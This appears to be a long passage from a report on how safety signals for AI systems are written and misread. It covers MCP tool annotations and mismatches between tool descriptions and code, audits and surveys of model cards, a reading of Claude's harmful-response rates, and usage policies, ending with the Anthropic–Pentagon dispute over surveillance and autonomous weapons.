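Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the official registry on 27 July 2026 and contacted every remote server in it. Of the 9,234 remote servers, 4,838 returned tools, 98,291 in total. Only 26.0% of the tools had no annotations.

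The destructive field was present on 65.8% of the tools, but a host could use it to assess risk for only 12.9%. On 52.8% of all tools, the field was redundant because the tool was also labelled read-only. Just 3.1% of tools were labelled destructive. The 65.8% figure could therefore be misread as evidence that server authors had assessed most tools for risk.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that users install on their own computers. In August 2026, he randomly selected 400 of those distributed through npm, a popular source of JavaScript software. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords, and only 195 started. Of the 2,766 tools they offered, 58.8% had no annotations, compared with 41.5% of tools on a hand-picked list of 24 well-known servers. Studies that rely on such lists therefore probably overstate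 how common annotations are.

Most of the difference between 26.0% and 58.8% comes from one publisher. It runs 1,274 of the servers in Trofimov and Novikov's census and supplies 45% of the tools, all with every field filled in. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no annotations.

The remaining gap of about 12 percentage points could reflect a real difference between remote and installed servers, or it could be chance. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers labelled all their tools and 122 labelled none, so his figure for 2,766 tools depends on the choices of 194 server authors. One server had 300 tools, about 11% of the total, so a different choice by its author would have changed the figure by almost as much as the gap.

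The two studies agree that whether a tool has labels depends mostly on who published it, and that a missing label gives a host weak evidence that the tool is dangerous. A complete set of labels doesn't show that anyone considered them carefully, either. The most common combination in the census, which made up 39.9% of all tools, was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. It was the large publisher's standard template, and its share fell to 7.3% when that publisher was excluded. The labels may still be accurate, since many tools only look things up, but Trofimov and Novikov could not check because they did not call any tools.

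### Descriptions that don't match the code

When a label is untrue, the error is in the signal, not in how it was read. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), offers some evidence on how common false signals are, though it examines the written descriptions that models use to choose tools rather than the four annotations.

Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. They asked it once whether the two matched and once whether they conflicted, then used a further step to settle contradictory answers. Of 19,200 tools, 17,030 had both a description and code to compare. The method found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the full 19,200. Of the 2,214 servers, 35% had at least one mismatch.

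The true share of mismatches among the 17,030 tools may be lower than the reported 11.2%. On 400 real tools that people had checked, about half of them with mismatches, the method found 192 of the 197 mismatches and wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 consistent tools. If those error rates held for the whole collection, where mismatches are much rarer, about a third of the flags would be mistaken and the true share would be about 8%.

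The most common problem, in 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but its code uploaded them to an outside service. Shi and colleagues think many mismatches arise by accident, for example when a programmer changes the code and forgets to update the description.

Another tool submits orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve each order in a confirmation prompt, but the code submits the order immediately. Shi and colleagues count this as a false claim, and it is false for a user who relies on it. But the description doesn't specify which program shows the prompt. The tool's author may have expected the host to show it, like the QGIS server's author. In that case, the false description came from a misunderstanding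 of what hosts do.

### Hint or contract

MCP's maintainers knew from the start that hosts might not be able to rely on annotations. During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to define every annotation as a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it.

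Model Context Protocol's maintainers defend this choice by arguing that labels can be useful without being reliable. A company that runs its own servers can trust their labels and skip needless prompts, and security software can combine a label with other evidence. Keeping labels optional also made it easy for developers to publish servers, though the maintainers acknowledge that coverage is uneven as a result. Because no label can make a dangerous tool safe, a company that needs to be certain that a tool can't send data out should block its network access instead.

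The maintainers suggest several tests for new annotations. One is to identify what a host would do differently because of the label. Another is to decide whether the label is a contract or a hint, which informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong. If a label is valuable only when it is true, its supporters want a contract, and the software that controls access or runs the tool should enforce it.

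This is a sensible test, but the answer depends on how the host uses the label. "Read-only" is a hint when the host displays it next to a tool's name, but it becomes more like a contract when the host uses it to skip a confirmation, which is the blog's example of what the label is for. The maintainers accept that skipping it is safe only with a trusted server. However, server developers can't see how a host uses the label, so they can't know how much care it needs.

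Users also disagree about whether they want better labels. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and prefer to confine the agent to an environment where it can do little damage. Large companies want more labels than MCP has.

### Proposals for new annotations

In March 2026, the maintainers' blog listed five open proposals. The most developed, by engineers at GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for trust and sensitivity. Its text on GitHub describes putting these labels on requests and responses, so that software could follow sensitive or untrusted data from one tool to the next. kapil8811 submitted experimental code for this proposal, titled *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, that would let a server declare how sensitive its data is, where the data goes and how severe the outcome of a call could be. A severity label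 would give a host more information than the present label, which only marks a tool as destructive or not. Of the other four proposals, one was for a broad set of labels for company policies and user interfaces, and three were for single labels covering unsafe output, secrets and trust.

A Model Context Protocol interest group now reviews such ideas, though it can only make recommendations. Its *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four draft proposals for discussion, including the trust and sensitivity labels and a way for a host to check a particular call before making it. That check would help with tools that are harmless with some inputs and destructive with others.

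As of 28 November 2026, Model Context Protocol's index of proposals listed none of these as accepted or final. The next version of the protocol is due on 30 March 2027, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets the deadline for finished proposals two and a half months earlier, in mid-January.

Adoption by then looks unlikely. The 16 November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) does not list labels for tool behaviour among its priorities, and proposals outside those priorities face a longer wait. The annotations it does mention label the intended audience and priority of a piece of content, and the maintainers may drop these annotations because few developers use them.

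The drafts mainly concern what servers declare about their tools and data, so they would not fix the problem with the database server, which could not find out whether the host asks its users for approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare this, so that a server could refuse only when nobody had asked the user. Servers would then have to decide whether to trust the host's declaration, just as hosts now have to decide whether to trust a server's labels. The closest idea in the roadmap, still under discussion, is a way to prove that a person is present, which would not show whether the host has asked that person for approval.

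## Audits and surveys: what model cards say and what their users look for

People read model cards, often only once and before their product exists, whereas a host application may read a tool's label every time it makes a call. If people misunderstand a card, no log records the mistake. Researchers have therefore studied cards by auditing what producers write and surveying the people who use them.

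### How many cards cover safety

Most audits use Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models for others to download. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models there in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had what the paper calls safety-specific fields. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) found far less documentation in an earlier, larger sample. Of 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024, only 15.9% documented any evaluation and 2.2% documented risks or limitations.

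The samples are very different. Chae and colleagues looked at popular models, many of them from companies such as Alibaba, Google and Meta. Chakraborti and colleagues covered most of the models that anyone could deploy from the site, and individuals had published nearly 88% of them. Their sample left out models whose files developers release only on request, which is how Meta distributes Llama.

The two teams also counted different things. Chakraborti and colleagues checked whether the developer had filled in the card's section on bias, risks and limitations, ignoring placeholder text such as "More information needed". Chae and colleagues describe a keyword search based on a list of AI risks from the US standards agency NIST.

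Some of these keywords are ordinary words in machine learning. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a card that mentions "multilingual capabilities" would seem to cover weapons. "Environment" counts towards environmental impact, even in an instruction to set up a Python environment, and "synthetic" counts towards abusive content, even in a description of training data. The two most common categories in the audit were information security (288 models) and weapons (256). Both include "capabilities" as a keyword, which may explain much of their lead over bias, in third place with 183.

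Neither team tried the other's method, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from sampling and how much from counting. But counting probably matters a great deal, because the share of models with a risk section stayed low even in Chakraborti and colleagues' more selective samples: 7.9% among 7,092 models with known size and training data, and 8.7% among 789 of those that had entered a popular leaderboard. Their method can also miss risks that a developer describes under a different heading. A policymaker who quoted either 75% or 2% as the share of models that "document safety" would be misreading the figure.

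### What the safety sections contain

Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content". That warning is true of every language model, so a deployer can't learn from it what the developer tested, how often the model failed, or what kind of request made it fail. Developers also rarely report in any standard way whether a model was trained on another model's outputs, so a deployer can't tell which model's refusal behavior it may have inherited.

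How much a card covered depended on who wrote it. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in coverage, but that result covers only models that were already popular. Among Chakraborti and colleagues' 7,092 models, those with more "likes" were somewhat more likely to document risks, although this finding depended on how the team transformed the data.

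Most of these gaps are missing signals, but a company can misread a gap if it assumes that the developer would have mentioned any serious problem. Suppose our retailer is choosing between two downloadable models, and only one card discusses bias. The difference may reflect the developers' writing habits, and the model with more listed problems may just be the one that somebody tested.

Chakraborti and colleagues found that models with a documented evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also having a risk section, after adjusting for factors such as team size. But a one-standard-deviation increase in leaderboard accuracy went with 53% lower odds of a risk section, so a retailer that picked from the top of the list would be less likely to get one. With only about 70 risk sections among the 789 models, this evidence is suggestive, and it doesn't show that chasing a high score makes developers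 careless.

Audits of what model cards say can't show how people use them. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats for AI documentation and 22 papers with evidence on how they work. They found little evidence that directly links documentation to better outcomes. In one of the studies, people who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. People without it often recognized similar concerns once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to decide what to do about them.

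Many practitioners skim the documentation and then ask a colleague, according to the same review. A retailer that uses another company's model usually has nobody to ask.

### Where each side looks for information

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had published language models on Hugging Face ("producers") and people who had used models from the site in software on GitHub ("consumers"). Between mid-April and mid-May 2026, 50 of the 697 invited producers (7.2%) and 95 of the 1,838 invited consumers (5.2%) took part. The first invitations went to a random sample, but more than half of the participants came from a second round aimed at recently active developers.

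The survey asked where 20 kinds of information about a model belong. Three of the results appear below.

| Information | Where producers put it | Where consumers expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Repository name (56.1%) | Model card (40.6%) |
| Training configuration | README file (67.5%) | Training configuration file (42.0%) |
| Evaluation results | README file (65.0%) | Model card (37.7%) |

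In the last row, producers and consumers may have used different names for the same document rather than disagreed. Hugging Face displays the file called README.md as the model card, as Chakraborti and colleagues explain, so a producer who answered "README" and a consumer who answered "model card" could both have meant that file. Some respondents, though, may have been thinking of a separate README on GitHub.

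The training configuration is a clearer case. A consumer who wants to reproduce a model needs the settings in a machine-readable file, and a paragraph in the README is less useful. Ajibode and colleagues conclude that better documentation won't be enough if people look for it in the wrong place. A consumer who doesn't find a test result where she expects it might decide nobody ran the test.

For 16 of the 20 kinds of information, the two groups' answers differed significantly on a chi-squared test, which estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference. If the groups didn't differ, 20 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average. Ajibode and colleagues planned to correct for this, using the Benjamini–Hochberg method, only on questions that allowed several answers. They seem to have left the 20 location tests uncorrected, and the paper doesn't give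 the individual p-values. All 16 differences would remain significant after the correction if their p-values were all 0.04 or lower, so most probably would. However, the test can't distinguish a real disagreement from a difference in vocabulary.

The evidence that consumers and producers worry about different things is weaker. Ajibode and colleagues report that incomplete or unclear documentation concerned 31.6% of consumers and 18.0% of producers. A chi-squared test on those percentages gives a p-value of about 0.08. The smallest p-value for any of the 11 risks is about 0.04, for reliance on upstream models that nobody maintains, which worried a larger share of producers than consumers. None of the 11 differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

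Many participants also skipped questions. The paper gives the share of consumers who found choosing a model neither easy nor hard as both 51.4% and 37.9%, which is consistent with 36 people out of the 70 who answered and 36 out of all 95. Counting only the people who seem to have answered the question about risks changes the p-values, but no difference remains statistically significant.

The consumers' most common worry, at 42.1%, was that a model would not perform as its developer claimed. The survey doesn't show whether such a gap would be a false signal, because the developer exaggerated, or a misreading, because the consumer didn't notice the developer's test conditions.

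The survey also covered lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a model descends. Lineage matters for safety because a fault in an early model can pass to its descendants. Only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers had been able to trace a model's lineage further back than its immediate parent. Both groups gave legal compliance as a leading reason for tracing lineage. Apart from compliance, producers mainly wanted to confirm where a model came from, and consumers wanted to know whether its data was biased and whether they could rely on the model.

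When asked what would help, both producers and consumers favoured standard names for models. Producers also favoured version numbers that show how much has changed and a diagram of each model's ancestry, while consumers favoured a compulsory template for model cards and a duty to disclose the models and data that a model depends on. One producer hoped that clear names would mean "I can stop bugging my coworkers", but most consumers have no such coworkers to ask. Both groups expected developers to resist machine-readable bills of materials. These preferences and reasons come largely from optional written answers, which two researchers sorted into themes, and the paper gives no significance tests for them.

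A compulsory template would probably burden producers more than consumers. Only 22.0% of producers reported fully documenting more than 80% of their models, and nearly two-thirds of those who answered said time pressure often or always prevented complete documentation. Few blamed commercial secrecy. This suggests that many gaps in cards result from lack of time, although people may be reluctant to admit secrecy in a survey.

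Ajibode and colleagues studied documentation in general. They asked people to rate ten kinds of information for choosing a model, including its size, licence and benchmark scores. None of the ten was a safety result, so the survey is only indirect evidence about safety signals.

### What downstream developers do about safety

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, asked developers directly about safety. They interviewed 18 who build software on models trained by others, recruiting 13 through Hugging Face and five through their own contacts. They then surveyed 86 developers from Prolific, an online panel, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses.

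Of the 18 interviewees, 14 described testing a model's safety. Only five described studying published information about the model's ethics and robustness beforehand, and eight trusted the company behind the model to have followed good practice. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers do too little when they choose a model. That conclusion depends heavily on the interviews, because the survey included only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Some interviewees may also have read a model card without mentioning it.

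If the pattern is real, some developers don't read the model card and rely on the producer's reputation instead. A reputation has no stated scope or test conditions, so our retailer could trust a company because its chatbot is safe and extend that trust to a bare model the company offers through an API.

Survey respondents agreed most strongly that poor documentation and a shortage of staff were challenges, and both scored 4.26 out of 5. The ranking means little, since 10 of the 11 challenges scored at least 4. The interviews show the problems more clearly. One developer found that the published benchmarks often didn't match the tasks and fields that mattered to the project. Another had to follow a rule against using "untrusted" third-party software, but the rule didn't define "untrusted", so the team sometimes had to decide what it meant.

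The incidents are a rough check on developers' priorities. Respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use the least important of eight concerns, although it still scored 4.21 out of 5. It played a part in 30.9% of the incidents. Problems with the content of training data scored highest but appeared in few incidents, perhaps because the public seldom sees them.

Some of those 270 cases of irresponsible or unintended use may have begun with a misreading. One interviewee described people using software for medical purposes without the necessary certification. These users could have misunderstood the software's stated limits, ignored them or never seen them. A misunderstanding caused harm only if understanding the limits would have changed what they did. Gao and colleagues classified what went wrong in each incident but did not connect the incidents to the developers they interviewed.

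### Reading one result

Even with a detailed card, a deployer needs to know how its own product differs from the test before it can use the results as a forecast. In the result from the first section, Claude responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API and to 99.53% on claude.ai. If our retailer receives a million messages a month and 0.1% are harmful, about 53 of those 1,000 harmful messages would get a harmful answer at the API rate, and about five at the claude.ai rate.

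| Condition | What Anthropic reports | What the retailer still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None for 94.67%, and its own for 99.53% | How the model behaves with the retailer's prompt |
| Filters | Both runs left out the extra safeguards used in production | What its own filters catch, and what happens next |
| Model version | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, names that it uses in two senses | Which version its software calls |
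| Language | One overall rate for each setting | The rate in each language its customers use |
| Judge | Conservative grading | Whether its own staff would call the same answers harmful |

The system prompt probably matters most here. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic attributes a similar gap to safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt, which helped in both single requests and longer conversations. A retailer whose prompt covers only parcels and refunds would have no reason to expect that benefit.

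Filters can change which model answers a request. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers dealt with this. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers as part of Fable's score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Both testers' approaches are reasonable, but a deployer who compared their scores would be comparing different things. None of these scores measures the underlying model without its safeguards.

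The version matters because both models and cards change quickly. The 94.67% result dates from September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. A retailer that upgrades needs the new result, and it should also record which edition of a card it read. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three places, so saved copies of the first edition have mislabeled charts.

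An overall rate can hide large differences between languages, as with the filter that nearly stopped working in Tamil. The choice of grader can matter as much. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, one grader found ten times as many harmful answers as another in the same set of responses. The true failure rate may be lower than 5.33% because the grading was conservative, but the size of the difference is unknown. A retailer might have stricter standards than Anthropic on some subjects, such as insults to its customers.

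The retailer could answer most of these questions by running a few hundred harmful requests through its finished product, in its customers' languages, and having its own staff grade the responses. It would then need Anthropic's figure mainly to choose which models to test.

### Was a card ever a promise?

A developer could object that a system card is a research document that describes what the company tested and found, and that nobody offered it as a warranty for someone else's product. On this view, the mistake is the retailer's if it relies on 94.67% as a guaranteed rate.

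The documents support this objection. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Chae and colleagues want cards to contain much more, but they include a similar caveat in their own template, calling it "not a guarantee of safe use". They also limit the template's claims to one release and tell anyone who modifies the model to test it again.

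Cards also have many readers besides deployers. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers make different decisions and that no single report can satisfy them all. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own recommendations on what companies should disclose, and Allison-Hope has it as a client. Their argument still fits the survey evidence. It makes sense to leave out the system prompt and filters for a researcher who wants a test that isolates the model, but a retailer wants to know how the whole product will behave.

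The objection is right about guarantees, but it doesn't excuse vague cards. Other researchers also need a result's test conditions to make much use of it, and Chae and colleagues found those conditions missing. Developers also expect customers to act on what they publish. In its short safety overview, OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor and refers readers to the full card. A busy deployer may read only the overview, and would then know that the model had improved but not whether it was safe enough for the deployer's purpose.

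Disclaimers can also serve the producer more than the reader. One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues described them as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures. A general warning that results may vary protects the producer from complaints but doesn't help a deployer decide what to test.

A specific limit is more useful. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies texts by a customer's own policy, OpenAI recommends against using the model as a chatbot. It explains that the safety results that follow describe the model's behaviour in chat because people could still download it and use it that way. A company that wants to filter comments can see from this that the results don't measure how well the model filters, and that it will have to find that information elsewhere or run its own test.

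## Usage policies: comparing the texts and one public dispute

A usage policy is supposed to bind deployers, not just inform them as a model card does. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) points out that a card may list unsuitable uses, but a company that ignores the list breaks no contract. Developers make a usage policy binding by including it in their terms of service or in the model's licence.

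### How a policy reaches the user

If the developer keeps a model on its own or a partner's servers, the policy reaches users through a series of contracts. The developer agrees limits with a cloud platform, the platform adds its own for the deployer, and the deployer writes terms for its users. The text can change at each step. According to Klyman, developers' contracts with platforms often restrict use, but it is unclear how much they differ from the published policies. If a model is downloadable, the developer has to distribute the policy with the licence and usually can't see how people use the model.

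A deployer can't find out what a policy allows by testing the model, because developers train models to follow a separate set of rules. A model might write a campaign leaflet even though its developer's policy forbids political campaigning.

Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 different prohibitions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Nine developers explicitly banned political uses such as campaigning, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Only seven explicitly banned weapons-related content.

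A deployer shouldn't assume a use is allowed just because a policy doesn't name it. All 30 policies prohibited illegal content in general terms, so a short policy can forbid much of what a long one spells out.

Klyman also measured agreement between each pair of policies, counting a category as agreement if both policies banned it or neither did. AWS offered models from Anthropic and six other developers in the study, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on less than 60% of categories. Under this measure, two policies that each ban only a few categories would agree on most categories, even if they banned different ones.

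But the length of Anthropic's policy doesn't fully explain its low scores. Meta's policy had 44 bans, and at least 13 of them must have been missing from Anthropic's longer list for the two to agree on less than 60% of categories. Some of these may differ from Anthropic's bans only in phrasing, since Klyman treated two bans as the same only if their wording was nearly identical.

A platform that sells many developers' models could enforce each policy separately, but Klyman found little evidence that platforms had built the means to do so. The platform could instead apply the strictest rule to every model. An AWS customer then could not use Amazon's own model for a political campaign, because Anthropic had forbidden that use of Claude.

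### Surveillance in three texts

Developers that ban surveillance can also mean different things by it. In 2024, Google's policy prohibited "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", while the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), an American research institute, singled out "military surveillance". Anthropic's terms for the US military prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

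The table applies each phrase to three invented cases. It takes each phrase alone, although the developers' other rules might also apply.

| Use of the model | Google, 2024 | AI2, 2024 | Anthropic's military terms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop tracks its visitors without asking them | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| An army watches soldiers at a foreign base | Banned, unless they consent | Banned | Allowed |
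| A military agency analyses location data that it bought on millions of Americans | Depends on whether accepting an app's terms counts as consent | Banned | Banned, if analysing bought data counts as surveillance |

Google's wording on surveillance depends on consent, AI2's on who is watching, and Anthropic's on the scale and on who is being watched. A compliance officer who checked only whether each policy mentioned surveillance would miss these differences.

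The wording also changes over time. Klyman notes that OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. A defence company relying on an older copy would have ruled out a model it might have been able to use. The Google and AI2 phrases above may also have changed since 2024.

A published policy may not apply to every customer. Anthropic's terms for the military had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy, and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Someone who read only the commercial policy could have misjudged what the military was allowed to do with Claude.

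### When the licence allows what the policy forbids

Many downloadable models have no usage policy, or one that is hard to find. Chae and colleagues audited the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 21.2% referred to a usage policy in their model cards. Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, covered 61.4% of the models. These licences let anyone use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose, provided they keep certain notices.

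The 21.2% is the share of models whose cards point to a usage policy, which is smaller than the share whose developers have one. The figure leaves out the Qwen models, which made up another 19.2% of the sample. Their developer, Alibaba, has published a usage policy on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. If Chae and colleagues had counted that policy, the share would have been about 40%.

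Suppose our retailer downloads a Qwen model to decide which customers may pay in instalments. The model card names the Apache licence, which allows this use. Alibaba's policy restricts high-risk uses, and lending decisions might count as one, but the retailer would have to search for the policy to find out.

The licence would probably prevail in a dispute. To enforce its policy, Alibaba would have to show that the retailer had agreed to it or had proper notice of it, and US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a company merely links to. Chae and colleagues also argue that Apache's broad grant of rights does not allow further limits on use.

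The two texts may conflict less than they appear to. The policy's penalties include warnings and removal, which Alibaba can impose on customers of its online service but not on someone who runs a downloaded copy. Alibaba may have written the policy mainly for the online service. If so, the two texts cover different situations, and a deployer needs to know which situation it is in.

A retailer that never learns of the policy is missing information rather than misreading it. But it would be misreading the licence if it took "Apache 2.0" to mean that Alibaba considers the model suitable for any lawful purpose, because open-source licences typically disclaim any warranty.

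A permissive label can also be incomplete. DeepSeek releases its distilled models under the MIT licence, but the licences of the models they were built on apply as well. A deployer that read only the MIT licence would miss the restrictions in Meta's usage policy, which apply to the distilled models built on Llama.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence with a usage policy attached, so that deployers would see both texts together. But a model with use restrictions would no longer count as open source, because the standard definition rules out limits on the field of use. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it doesn't, a developer may be unable to enforce even the restrictions in its licence. Klyman still expects most companies to comply, because they avoid legal risk.

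### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented dispute over a usage policy involves the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the department has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The department got the model through other companies' platforms, and those companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

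The policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people by itself, throughout. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically and could not directly see how the military used its model.

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

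Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the proposed guardrails "just not workable". Amodei objected that the Department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

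### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the Department in two courts because the Department had relied on two laws. On 27 August 2026, the federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and the court held that Anthropic did not fit the definition.

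The government first argued that Anthropic might have a back door into its deployed models. By the time of the ruling, it had backed away from that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic. The court accepted that the Department could choose another supplier, but did not accept that it could punish Anthropic.

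On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Department's exclusion of Claude under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At a hearing in May, two of the three judges had seemed to favour that view. One worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it a "fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

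On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad intent. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

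### What OpenAI accepted

On the day of Hegseth's deadline, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to contracts allowing "all lawful purposes". The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that his company shared Anthropic's red lines, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI then announced a new agreement with the Pentagon. Palazzolo (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action* that the agreement seemed to include at least some terms that Anthropic had rejected.

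Altman's two positions are compatible if OpenAI meant to protect its red lines by other means than Anthropic's. In a leaked memo quoted in the California ruling, Amodei referred to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on. He dismissed it as "safety theater", but he was a competitor who had just lost the business. A technical safeguard could in principle work better than a contract if the developer can't monitor compliance, but it could also work worse, because an engineer might change it without anyone renegotiating the contract.

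Altman also told his staff that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were good or bad, according to a partial transcript quoted by Techdirt. A company can hold that view and still refuse whole categories of use. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei likewise accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

### A dispute about words or about power?

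Some of the dispute looks like misreading. In a memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have thought it was offering flexibility, while Michael heard a demand for a veto over operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

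Michael's memo also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although the contract clearly allowed it. The complaint came from a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude was capable of the task or thought the operation was wrong. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

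The two sides also understood "mass surveillance" differently. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. If it is always illegal, a contract for "all lawful uses" already excludes it and Anthropic's ban adds nothing. But Amodei pointed out to Michael that US law permits some domestic surveillance.

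Government agencies can buy Americans' browsing histories and location data from commercial brokers. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* describes this practice as lightly regulated. Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon and Anthropic could therefore both promise not to conduct "mass surveillance" and still disagree about whether an agency could use Claude to analyse data it had bought.

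However, both sides knew about this difference. According to Coinlive's summary of his leaked memo, Amodei wrote that the Department had asked late in the talks to remove a clause about collecting and analysing data in bulk. If that is accurate, the Department understood what the clause would prevent and didn't want it, so the two sides disagreed about the clause rather than misreading it.

The scope of the ban on autonomous weapons was also unclear. Parnell said the Department didn't want weapons that operate "without human involvement", which sounds close to Anthropic's position. But Michael rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, and a system that shoots down incoming missiles may have to act before a person can approve it. In December, Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about a missile attack on the United States outraged Michael, according to *Pentagon’s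 Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026).

The dispute was mostly about whether a supplier may set limits at all. Differences in meaning made it worse, and better definitions might have settled those, but not the question of authority. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but objected that other suppliers would never have "any veto power" over the Department. Michael also held that the government should have the final say on how it uses the technology, according to a person familiar with the talks quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

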